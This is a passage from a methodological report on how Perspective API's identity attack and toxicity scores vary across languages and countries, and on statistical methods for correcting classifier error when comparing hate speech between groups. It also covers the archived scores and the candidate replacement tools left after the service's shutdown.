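| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.21 | 200 |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.12 | 50 |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.11 | 55 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.08 | 30 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.08 | 65 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.02 | 4 |

Hate is so rare that a random ranking would reach only about 0.002, so the English figure of 0.11, though low, is about 55 times the chance level.

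Precision falls as hate gets rarer, so the raw figures are a poor way to compare the model's performance across languages. For example, a threshold that catches half the hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of the others has a precision of 23% at the French base rate and 5% at the Portuguese one. Dividing average precision by the base rate helps, but it favours languages where hate is rare, because average precision can't exceed 1.

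The Portuguese result is also based on only 32 hateful tweets, so the positions of a few tweets near the top of the ranking could change it a good deal. A hateful tweet in first place adds 1/32, or about 0.03, to the average, but it adds only about 0.003 if ten harmless tweets rank above it.

Perspective API performs worst on Turkish, which has the lowest average precision despite having the second-highest base rate. Its lack of support for Turkish is a more likely cause than inconsistent labels, since the annotators agreed more on Turkish than on any other language (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65, against 0.36 for Spanish). Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) note this lack of support in *HATEDAY*, an earlier study of tweets from the same day. They also estimated how much of the hate moderators would find by reading the 10% of tweets that the best public model, usually Perspective API, scored highest.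 The share was 70% to 90% in most languages and countries, but only 40% in Turkish.

### Benchmarks against random tweets

*HATEDAY* also compares the average precision of identity attack scores on existing academic datasets, HateCheck's test sentences in each language, and 20,000 random tweets per language. Its definition of hate includes attacks on political groups, such as calling the Greens vermin, so its figures for random tweets differ from the later figures above.

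| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| German | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Portuguese | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Indonesian | 0.66 | – | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| English | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Turkish (unsupported) | 0.31 | – | 0.07 |

Part of the drop comes from differences in how much hate the datasets contain. About 70% of HateCheck's cases are hateful, so even a random ranking would score about 0.70 there. Academic datasets also contain much more hate than random samples of tweets do.

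But the benchmarks are a bad guide even to which languages have the best results. English has one of the best results on academic datasets but one of the worst on random tweets, while the French result is nearly the same on both.

The amount of labelled data doesn't seem to explain these gaps. Across the eight languages and four countries, Tonneau and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of labelled texts and the best model's performance on random tweets. Performance did correlate strongly (0.76) with how closely the targets of hate in academic datasets match those in real tweets. Political hate, for example, makes up as much as 66% of the hate in the German sample, but few datasets cover it. A poor match could explain why English does poorly despite having the most data, but the correlation is based on only twelve data points, and places with a good match may differ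 in other ways too.

### Countries that share a language

Tonneau and colleagues also drew samples from four countries where English dominates on Twitter. Identity attack's average precision was 0.28 in India, 0.10 in Kenya and 0.05 in Nigeria. In the United States, another classifier had the highest average precision, 0.07, so identity attack's was no higher.

The gap between India and Nigeria is almost as wide as the gap between French and Turkish. Much of it comes from the difference in base rates, which were 0.56% in India and 0.17% in Nigeria. The score did about 50 times better than chance in India and Kenya and about 30 times better in Nigeria. The country samples are less representative than the language samples, because the researchers could identify the country of only about a quarter of users.

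In Nigeria, which tool performs best seems to depend on the definition of hate. In *HATEDAY*, a classifier built for Nigerian tweets had an average precision of 0.31, compared with 0.09 for identity attack, but the annotation guidelines drew partly on the definition used to train that classifier. In the later study, which followed Twitter's policy and used a larger sample, identity attack had the highest average precision, at 0.05.

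Local vocabulary is another source of differences between countries. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) studied 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, testing only the toxicity score. For each country, they picked out words that were more common in tweets with high toxicity scores than in both the country's other tweets and toxic tweets elsewhere. They then replaced "person" with each noun or name in 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", and recorded how the scores changed. People from each country also rated how offensive the words were.

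In the tests, some offensive sentences scored too low and some harmless ones scored too high. A sentence with a common Hindi obscenity scored 0.10, and the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. A sentence with an Indian insult that blends "press" and "prostitute" scored 0.18, but 0.71 when the insult was spelled out in ordinary English. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. Words such as "Muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores, but raters in India found them no more offensive than words that hardly affected the scores.

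The low score for the Hindi obscenity wouldn't be an error in an identity attack score, because the word doesn't attack a group. The weak response to local slurs and the strong response to "Tamilian" would matter much more, but Ghosh and colleagues didn't test whether identity attack scores show the same problems. Their results also predate Jigsaw's multilingual model, which handles mixed-language text better.

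Identity attack scores ranked Indian tweets fairly well even though the toxicity model seemed to recognize little Indian vocabulary. One possible explanation is that 41% of the Indian hate in *HATEDAY* concerned religion and mostly targeted Muslims. Such tweets often name the group, and the score is highly sensitive to group names.

### German toxicity scores

The clearest evidence that scores differ in scale between languages comes from Nogara and colleagues, who asked whether German text gets higher toxicity scores than comparable text in other languages. They first compared 2.67 million random tweets from 11 European countries and found a median score of 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because people in German-speaking countries might tweet more rudely.

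To hold the content fixed, the researchers used tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, about 1.2 million in German and 1.5 million in Italian. The median toxicity score was 0.132 for German and 0.026 for Italian. They then translated the tweets into English with software, and the German median fell to 0.012. In a random sample of 10,000 German tweets, the median difference between the original's score and the translation's was 0.085. For Italian tweets, it was close to zero.

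Translation software might drop slang and swear words, which would lower the English scores. To check this, Nogara and colleagues translated 10,000 Italian tweets into German and English, and got similar results. They also scored summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia articles that exist in both German and English. The German summaries scored higher, even though encyclopedia articles are rarely rude.

Even a shift of 0.085 has a large effect on the share of tweets flagged. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove ten times as many of the German tweets as of their English translations. Across all thresholds, the median increase in the share flagged was about 430%. This casts doubt on some published comparisons. For example, Hoseini and colleagues found that German Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory were more toxic than English ones, but the difference in language alone might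 have produced that result.

Nogara and colleagues also report that the gap between a tweet's German and English scores correlates at 0.9 with its German score. They conclude that the service overestimates toxicity most for the most toxic German tweets. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the gap is the German score minus the English one. If nearly all the English scores are close to zero, the gap almost equals the German score, so the two must rise together.

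The cause remains unknown. Letters such as "ä" and "ö" don't explain it, since tweets without them had almost the same median. Hartmann and colleagues consider this one drawback of relying on a closed model, because researchers could measure its biases but not explain them.

### One identity attack threshold in three languages

Nogara and colleagues scored only toxicity and left the other attributes to future research. The closest thing to a test of identity attack is in *Multilingual HateCheck*, which Jigsaw commissioned. In February 2022 the researchers applied a threshold of 0.5 to the test cases in German, Italian and Portuguese, the only three of their ten languages with an identity attack score at the time. They published F1 for the hateful and the non-hateful cases. These figures imply approximate error rates if about 70% of the cases in each language are hateful, as in the whole collection:

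| Language | F1, hateful | F1, non-hateful | Average F1 | Hateful cases flagged (implied) | Non-hateful cases flagged (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 89% | 53% |
| Italian | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 56% | 11% |
| Portuguese | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 93% | 64% |

The score's average F1 is about the same in all three languages, but the implied error rates are very different. The same threshold flags about 78% of all the German cases, 42% of the Italian ones and 84% of the Portuguese ones. If these were posts from three forums, a researcher would conclude that the Portuguese forum was twice as hateful as the Italian one, even though both contain the same share of hate. The threshold is far too low for Portuguese, although the score ranks Portuguese cases well (identity attack's average precision on the Portuguese HateCheck cases was 0.95 in *HATEDAY*).

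The German result is close to the English one from the original HateCheck, where the score flagged about 90% of hateful cases and 52% of non-hateful ones. These results show no sign that German identity attack scores run higher than English ones. Italian is the exception, although Italian toxicity scores matched English ones in Nogara and colleagues' tests. Subtracting 0.085 from German identity attack scores would therefore be a mistake, as would assuming that Italian ones need no adjustment.

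These comparisons are rough because native speakers adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally, and because the targeted groups differ (Jews and refugees in German, Muslims and immigrants in Italian). The English test also took place 14 months earlier, possibly on a different model. But differences in wording seem unlikely to explain a false positive rate of 11% in one language and 64% in another.

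### German newspaper comments

*Digital Guardians* tested Perspective API on 1,592 comments from German online newspapers, of which moderators and other annotators had labelled 329 as hate speech. The researchers took each comment's highest score over the six main attributes and tried three thresholds:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 45% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 2% |

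At a threshold of 0.8, within the range recommended for research, the service flagged seven comments, including six of the 329 hateful ones. A comment was flagged if the highest of its scores passed the threshold, so the recall in the table is an upper limit for identity attack alone at each threshold. However, the definition of hate speech was broad and included insults and vulgar language that an identity attack score should ignore.

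Some apparent false alarms were hateful comments mislabeled as harmless. The researchers had annotators review 313 comments whose labels disagreed with GPT-4o's, an older OpenAI model, and then changed 201 of the labels, mostly from harmless to hateful. With the new labels, precision at a threshold of 0.38 rose to 72%, but recall rose only to 52%. At a threshold of 0.8, recall remained below 2%.

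The low recall can be consistent with the finding that German toxicity scores are too high, because a shift that lifts many harmless tweets from 0.01 to 0.10 needn't push hateful comments past 0.8. The texts also differ, and the newspaper test used the service as of June 2024, months after Nogara and colleagues had finished scoring. A researcher who knew only that German scores ran high might raise the threshold for German and miss nearly all the hate in these comments.

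In the same test, the service returned errors for some comments in dialect when the researchers didn't specify the language. Their program counted these comments as harmless, including one crude insult. The errors stopped once they set the language to German. In a comparison of countries, counting such errors as harmless would lower the share of flagged posts wherever people write more dialect or mix languages. Researchers should therefore set the language and report how many posts have no score.

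### What a cross-language comparison needs

*Catalyst of hate?* (2023), by Czymara and colleagues, is a typical case. According to Nogara and colleagues, it examined YouTube comments after Islamist terror attacks and counted a comment as an ethnic insult if its identity attack score exceeded 0.9. This classified 2.7% of the French comments, 5.4% of the German ones and 6.3% of the British ones as insults. British commenters may have posted ethnic insults more than twice as often as French ones, or the 0.9 threshold may be stricter in French than in English, which would produce the same figures.

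To separate these explanations, a researcher needs labels from people who know each language and country, all working from the same definition of hate. The labels show what the threshold does in each language. For example:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 2% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Share of posts flagged | 5.8% | 2.0% |

Language A has nearly three times as many flagged posts as language B, even though language B has twice as much hate. The researcher can bring the false positive rates closer together by choosing a separate threshold for each language. Recall may still differ, so the study has to report both the false positive rate and the false negative rate for every language.

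Flagging the top 1% of posts in each language is not a substitute, because it makes the flagged shares identical whatever the posts contain.

The amount of labelling needed also varies between languages. At the base rates Tonneau and colleagues found, a random sample needs about 17,000 tweets in French, or about 94,000 in Portuguese, to include 100 hateful ones.

A researcher without labeled posts can repeat the translation test on a sample of posts, using identity attack scores instead of toxicity scores. If scores change sharply when posts are translated without changing their meaning, the raw averages are not comparable across languages. The test can't show which language's scores are more accurate, and translation may lose the slurs and coded terms that matter most.

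Comparisons within one language are more reliable than comparisons across languages. If French scores are too low by the same amount before and after an attack, that error can't explain a rise in the share of French comments flagged. Czymara and colleagues' finding that hostile comments increased after attacks is therefore less vulnerable to language bias than their ranking of the three countries.

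## Correcting a comparison and repeating it after the shutdown

Human labels from each compared group show how often the score is wrong for that group. Researchers can also use the labels to correct a comparison for these errors and estimate how much hate each group contains.

### From the flagged share to the true share

The observed share of flagged posts depends on the true share of hateful posts *b*, recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*:

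observed share = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*) = *f* + *b*(*r* − *f*)

Subtracting *f* and dividing by *r* − *f* gives:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists correct infection rates for faulty test kits in the same way.

Suppose Perspective API flags 5% of the posts in forum A and 9% in forum B. Based on labels, recall is 60% in both forums, but the false positive rate is 2% in A and 6% in B, perhaps because B's members more often quote hateful remarks to condemn them.

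| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 5% | 9% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 6% |
| Calculation | (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) | (0.09 − 0.06) / (0.60 − 0.06) |
| True share | 5.2% | 5.6% |

The gap shrinks from 4 points to about 0.4, so roughly nine tenths of it was error.

The formula needs many labelled posts to give a precise estimate. If a researcher labels 500 random posts in each forum and estimates the error rates from them, the corrected gap has a margin of error of about 5 points. If the researcher instead ignores Perspective API and counts the hateful posts among the same 1,000, the margin is about 3 points. The formula is more useful when the researcher already has precise error rates for each group, or wants to know whether Perspective API's errors could explain a published gap.

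Researchers who label a larger share of high-scoring posts than of low-scoring ones also have to weight the labels. If they label one in ten high-scoring posts and one in a thousand low-scoring ones, each labelled low-scoring post represents 1,000 posts. Without the weights, recall will look too high.

### Why a larger sample does not cure differential error

Differential error means that the classifier makes more errors, or different ones, in one compared group than in the other. If both forums had the same recall and false positive rate, the errors would only shrink the gap:

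observed gap = (recall − false positive rate) × true gap

If the classifier flagged 60% of hateful posts and 2% of non-hateful posts on both forums, a true gap of 4 points would be measured as 2.3 points, but the forum with more hate would still have the higher rate. Error rates that differ between forums can create a gap, hide one or reverse it. In the example, B's higher false positive rate accounts for 3.8 points of the measured 4-point gap.

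With 1,000 posts per forum, the 95% confidence interval for the observed gap runs from about 1.8 to 6.2 points. With a million posts per forum, it runs from 3.9 to 4.1. Both intervals exclude the true gap of 0.4 points, but the larger study looks much more convincing. Scoring more posts reduces random error but leaves B's false positive rate at 6%.

Each group needs its own error rates. Pooling the labels from both forums gives a false positive rate of about 4%, and applying that rate to both forums gives corrected shares of 1.8% and 8.9%. The gap is then 7 points, which is further from the true gap than the uncorrected one.

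### What errors did to regressions on Civil Comments

Many studies compare groups with a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while the others stay fixed. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) tested how classifier errors affect these regressions. They used 448,000 comments from Civil Comments that already had human labels for toxicity and the identities mentioned. They collected Perspective API's toxicity scores in November 2022 and ran each of two regressions twice, once with the human labels and once with the API's classifications.

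The API classified 92% of the comments correctly, but it was more likely to wrongly flag those that raters had marked as mentioning race or ethnicity. The correlation between these mentions and the errors was only 0.12, yet it was enough to change both results:

- The first regression predicted whether a comment mentioned race or ethnicity from its toxicity and its number of likes. The human labels showed a direct relationship with likes, which the API's classifications failed to detect.
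- The second predicted toxicity from likes and mentions of race or ethnicity. The API's classifications showed that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic. The human labels showed no detectable relationship.

The classifier's errors hid one relationship and made another appear where there was none. In general, such errors can strengthen or create a finding as well as weaken it. Many researchers assume they can only weaken it, which is true in the simplest regressions with random errors.

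The published F1 for toxicity, 0.79, seems too high. About 11% of the comments were toxic and 8% of all comments were misclassified, so F1 can't exceed about 0.73. The researchers' code, hosted by Community Data Science, leaves out the last division in the F1 formula, and restoring it gives roughly 0.63. The mistake barely affects the code's result for identity attack. At a threshold of 0.5, the identity attack score was 97% accurate but had an F1 of only about 0.5. Only some 13,000 of the comments were identity attacks, so a program that never flagged anything would also have been 97% accurate.

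TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a correction called maximum likelihood adjustment. It fits the regression together with a second model that describes how the classifier's errors depend on the true label and the other variables. The method uses a post's label if it has one, and otherwise accounts for both possible labels, weighting each by its probability.

When comparing hate between groups, this amounts to using the equation for the observed share with separate error rates for each group, but a regression can also include other variables, such as a post's length. The researchers applied the method to both Civil Comments regressions, using 10,000 randomly chosen human labels, about 2% of the total, and report that it worked.

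They also tested it on simulated data with classifiers that were only 72% to 74% accurate. In one simulation with differential error, the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign. Of the four correction methods, only maximum likelihood adjustment gave estimates that approached the true value in every scenario. Another method uses only summary error rates and needs no labelled posts, but it can't handle differential error. When the classifier measured the outcome and its errors were differential, even the best method needed the larger datasets to do much better than the labelled posts alone. The researchers therefore recommend analysing the labelled posts first, since they may already answer the question.

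The method assumes that the error model includes every variable related to the errors, and that the human labels are correct. If raters mistake counterspeech for hate in one forum, the correction will reproduce their mistake.

Few researchers correct their results for classifier errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used machine learning to classify text and found that 85% reported how well the classifier performed, but only one corrected for its errors.

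### Calibrate-Extrapolate

Labelling a new sample every week is expensive for a study that follows several platforms over time. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) describes how to label one sample and reuse the result.

In the calibration phase, a researcher scores every post in a collection, called the base dataset, and has people label a sample spread across the range of scores. The researcher then uses the labels to fit a curve that converts each score into the probability that a post is toxic or hateful. The average of these probabilities over the base dataset estimates the share of its posts that are toxic or hateful.

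In the extrapolation phase, the researcher scores new collections without labelling them. This only works if something stays the same, and there are two options:

- **A stable calibration curve.** A post that scores 0.8 has the same chance of being hateful in both collections.
- **Stable score distributions.** Hateful posts have the same spread of scores in both collections, and so do harmless posts. Only the proportion of hateful posts changes. The correction formula relies on a version of this assumption when a researcher borrows error rates from another collection.

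The two assumptions usually conflict, because when only the base rate changes, the meaning of a score of 0.8 changes with it.

Wu and Resnick simulated what happens when a researcher picks the wrong assumption:

| What really stayed stable | Classifier | Estimate assuming a stable curve | Estimate assuming stable distributions | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions | Strong | 53% | 60% | 60% |
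| Distributions | Weak | 24% | 61% | 60% |
| Curve | Strong | 58% | 63% | 60% |
| Curve | Weak | 33% | 98% | 33% |

With the right assumption, even a weak classifier gives a good estimate. With the wrong one, a weak classifier gives a very inaccurate estimate, though the error is tolerable if the classifier is strong. Studies of hate on social media are probably closer to the weak case, because identity attack scores do a poor job of separating hateful from harmless tweets in ordinary samples.

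They then estimated the toxicity of comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube for each week of 2022. To keep the topics the same, they took equal numbers of comments about each story from each platform. The base dataset came from August 2021. Five crowdworkers labelled each of about 1,150 comments per platform, making about 17,300 judgments in all, at a target wage of $15 an hour. If each judgment took half a minute, pay would total about $2,200.

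The resulting estimates were 12.9% for YouTube, 9.4% for Twitter and 7.8% for Reddit. But in late 2022, Twitter was more toxic than Reddit if the curve was assumed to be stable, and less toxic if the distributions were. The choice of assumption affected the results far more than sampling error did, and a confidence interval doesn't account for that choice.

Wu and Resnick think a stable curve is often more plausible on social media, where the words of a post cause readers to see it as toxic. This argument is weaker for comparing hate between communities, because a post that scores 0.8 in a forum full of counterspeech is less likely to be hateful than one that scores 0.8 in a forum full of slurs. Wu and Resnick suggest running the analysis with two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which the results agree. A more direct test is to label a second sample from one of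 the new collections and check what stayed stable.

### Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning

Two other methods avoid assumptions about how the classifier errs. They require labels from every compared group instead.

Prediction-powered inference starts with the classifier's estimate and corrects it by the average error in a random labelled sample:

estimate = share flagged in the whole group + (share hateful in the sample − share flagged in the sample)

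If Perspective API flags 9% of forum B's posts and 9.1% of the labelled sample from that forum, and raters find 5.5% of the sample hateful, the estimated share of hateful posts on the forum is 9 + (5.5 − 9.1) = 5.4%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the classifier is, as long as the labels are correct and the sample is random. Differences in the classifier's error rates between forums don't bias the comparison, because each forum has its own correction.

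A bad classifier still makes the estimate less precise. In forum B, the API misclassifies about 8% of posts, more than the 5.6% that are hateful, so this simple version is less precise than using the labels alone. A refined version gives the classifier less weight when it is less informative. With this version, *n* labels give about the same precision as *n* / (1 − *ρ*²) labels without a classifier, where *ρ* is the correlation between flags and labels. For forum B, *ρ*² is about 0.19, so 1,000 labels give about the same precision as 1,230 would without the classifier. Scoring the whole forum therefore saves a modest amount of labeling, though a more accurate classifier would save more.

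Design-based supervised learning lets the researcher label some kinds of post more often than others, provided every post has a known chance of selection above zero. It replaces each post's classification with an adjusted value:

adjusted value = classification + (label − classification) / chance of selection

The second part applies only to labelled posts. Suppose two harmless posts are flagged, so both have a classification of 1, and each has a 50% chance of being selected for labelling. If the researcher labels one of them, its adjusted value is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.5 = −1. The other keeps its value of 1, so the average is 0, which is correct for two harmless posts. The researcher can then use the adjusted values in a regression.

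Coded hate can make the results unstable if the researcher labels very few low-scoring posts. For example, if an unflagged post had a 1% chance of being selected for labeling and turns out to be hateful, its adjusted value is 100.

### The archived scores

All these methods will work with any classifier after Perspective API closes. Checking an old comparison is harder, because it requires the original scores.

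The archive that Hartmann and colleagues released contains scores for all six main attributes, collected between 22 May and 28 August 2026. They submitted 6.16 million records from 77 datasets and got scores for 5.9 million, or 95.7%. Most failures were in languages that Perspective API doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Nearly two million of the records come from Civil Comments. The archive also includes HateCheck, HateXplain, RealToxicityPrompts and about 500,000 records from *HATEDAY*.

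Each record has an identifier, the scores, the language and the time of the request, but not the text or the model version. Anyone who wants to read a scored post has to find it in the original dataset, and some social media posts may no longer be available. The time of the request is the best available substitute for the model version.

With the archive, a researcher can check how the last versions of the models scored texts that already have human labels. For example, the archived HateCheck scores let a researcher repeat the December 2020 identity attack test on a recent model. A researcher can also measure error rates separately for each target group. Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges* has 2023 toxicity scores for RealToxicityPrompts, so a researcher can compare two versions of the model on those texts.

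Researchers can't use the archive to confirm most published comparisons, because most of its datasets are labelled test sets or benchmarks for language models, not the posts that social scientists compared. If researchers scored their own dataset of tweets in 2021 and didn't keep the scores, nobody can recover them, and scores from 2026 may differ because Jigsaw kept retraining the models. Researchers also can't use the archive to score text that isn't in it.

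Researchers can still score their own collections until 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues recommend recording the date and the threshold along with the scores. Labelled posts are the most useful to score, because comparing the scores with the labels shows what the scores meant in that collection.

### What could replace the identity attack score

Detoxify, a set of open-source models trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, is the closest substitute for Perspective API. Its identity attack category uses Jigsaw's definition, and anyone can keep a copy of the model and get the same score for the same text years later. But it covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective API's 18, and according to its documentation, it rates swearing as toxic whatever the author's intent. Shen and colleagues tested eight detectors, including two versions of Detoxify, and both versions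 ranked below Perspective API on machine-written text. Since Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's labels, it probably shares some of Perspective API's biases, so if both tools rate one forum as more hateful, the second result only weakly confirms the first.

**OpenAI's moderation endpoint** is a free service with 13 fixed categories, including hate. It did slightly better than Perspective API in the same test, though it also did much worse on text by GPT-4 (an F1 of 0.658). Hartmann and colleagues object that it has the same problem as Perspective API. OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" without changing the name, and it could close the service, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective API.

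Open-weight guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are language models made to check text against a written policy. A researcher can download one, keep it unchanged, and supply the study's own definition of hate speech. In principle, this solves the mismatch between identity attack and hate speech. But studies with different policy texts use different measures, so researchers have to publish the exact wording of theirs.

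**Language model judges** are general models that researchers ask to rate or label posts. Researchers can give them instructions about context, such as how to distinguish using a slur from quoting it. They can still be inaccurate, as GPT-5.1's low precision on ordinary tweets showed. According to the review of earlier research in *xList-Hate* (2026), different models often disagree strongly about the same text and don't apply a stable, shared definition of hate speech. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) attributes differences between models to censorship as companies deploy it, not to safety training alone. A company can change such restrictions without telling researchers.

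For long-running comparisons, a downloadable model is the safest choice because the researcher can keep it. Hartmann and colleagues also recommend one, but they found no existing classifier with both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures.

### How far the systems disagree about each group

Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They built 958,500 hostile sentences by combining the words "all" or "some" with 125 groups, about 55 hostile phrases and optional calls to action. Every group appears in the same 7,668 sentences, so differences between groups can't come from the rest of the text. They also built about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences.

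The study used Perspective API's toxicity score to measure hate, rather than its identity attack score. It tested language models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. It had no human labels, so the results show where the systems disagree but not which is right.

The average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation endpoint. Part of this difference is only a difference in scale. The researchers asked the language models to rate hate speech from 1 to 10, where 10 meant extreme, while the moderation services return their confidence that a text is hateful. The gaps between groups within each system are more informative:

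| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Mistral moderation endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |

A researcher using OpenAI's endpoint would conclude that Christians face far worse hostility than "woke people", while one using Mistral's would find almost no difference. OpenAI's result isn't necessarily an error, since its definition of hate covers religion but not political views. But someone who switched from Perspective API to OpenAI's endpoint would see a large new difference between the two groups even though the sentences were identical.

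For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation of the seven systems' average scores was above 0.2. The systems agreed most on a few severe slurs. They were more consistent about sexual orientation, gender and race than about education or interest groups such as animal rights activists.

The systems' scores also differed widely for positive sentences containing slurs. When the slurs were anti-Black, Claude's average scores were between 0.86 and nearly 1, while OpenAI's endpoint averaged between 0.02 and 0.14. A forum where members use reclaimed slurs could therefore look extremely hateful with one tool and harmless with the other. For positive sentences without slurs, Perspective API and Mistral's endpoint averaged about 0.1, five times as high as the other systems' averages.

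The choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the prompt did. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, repeating each ten times. Each language model's results were consistent across prompts (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9), but results differed substantially between models. Prompt wording may matter more for real posts because they are more ambiguous than these template sentences.

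### Joining old and new scores

A researcher who has Perspective API scores up to 2026 can't simply continue the series with another tool. Suppose the API flags 5% of posts in forum A and 9% in forum B, and a new tool, run on the same posts, flags 6% in each forum. If the researcher switches tools in January 2027, hate will seem to rise in A and fall by a third in B, even if nobody writes differently.

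Using a single conversion factor for both forums doesn't solve this. If the forums are the same size, the old tool flags 7% overall and the new one 6%, so the researcher might multiply the old figures by 6/7. Forum A's rate would then seem to rise from 4.3% to 6%, and forum B's to fall from 7.7% to 6%. Each forum needs its own conversion, based on texts from that forum that both tools have scored.

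Wu and Resnick faced a similar break when Perspective API's scores dropped in May 2022. They had scores from both versions for the same labelled comments, so they could fit a separate calibration curve for each version. Their estimates based on these curves changed little at the break, while the uncorrected averages fell sharply. After the shutdown, nobody can get Perspective API scores for new texts, so the shared texts will have to be ones that already have them. Texts from the archive are a poor substitute for posts from the forums.

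If the researcher still has all the old posts, rescoring the whole series with the new tool is simpler. The researcher then needs the old scores only to check whether the original finding depended on Perspective API. The new tool's errors may still vary from year to year as slang and topics change, so each period needs its own labelled sample. If posts from each forum and period are labelled under the same definition of hate speech, the researcher can compare estimates of the true share of hateful posts even if the tool changes again.
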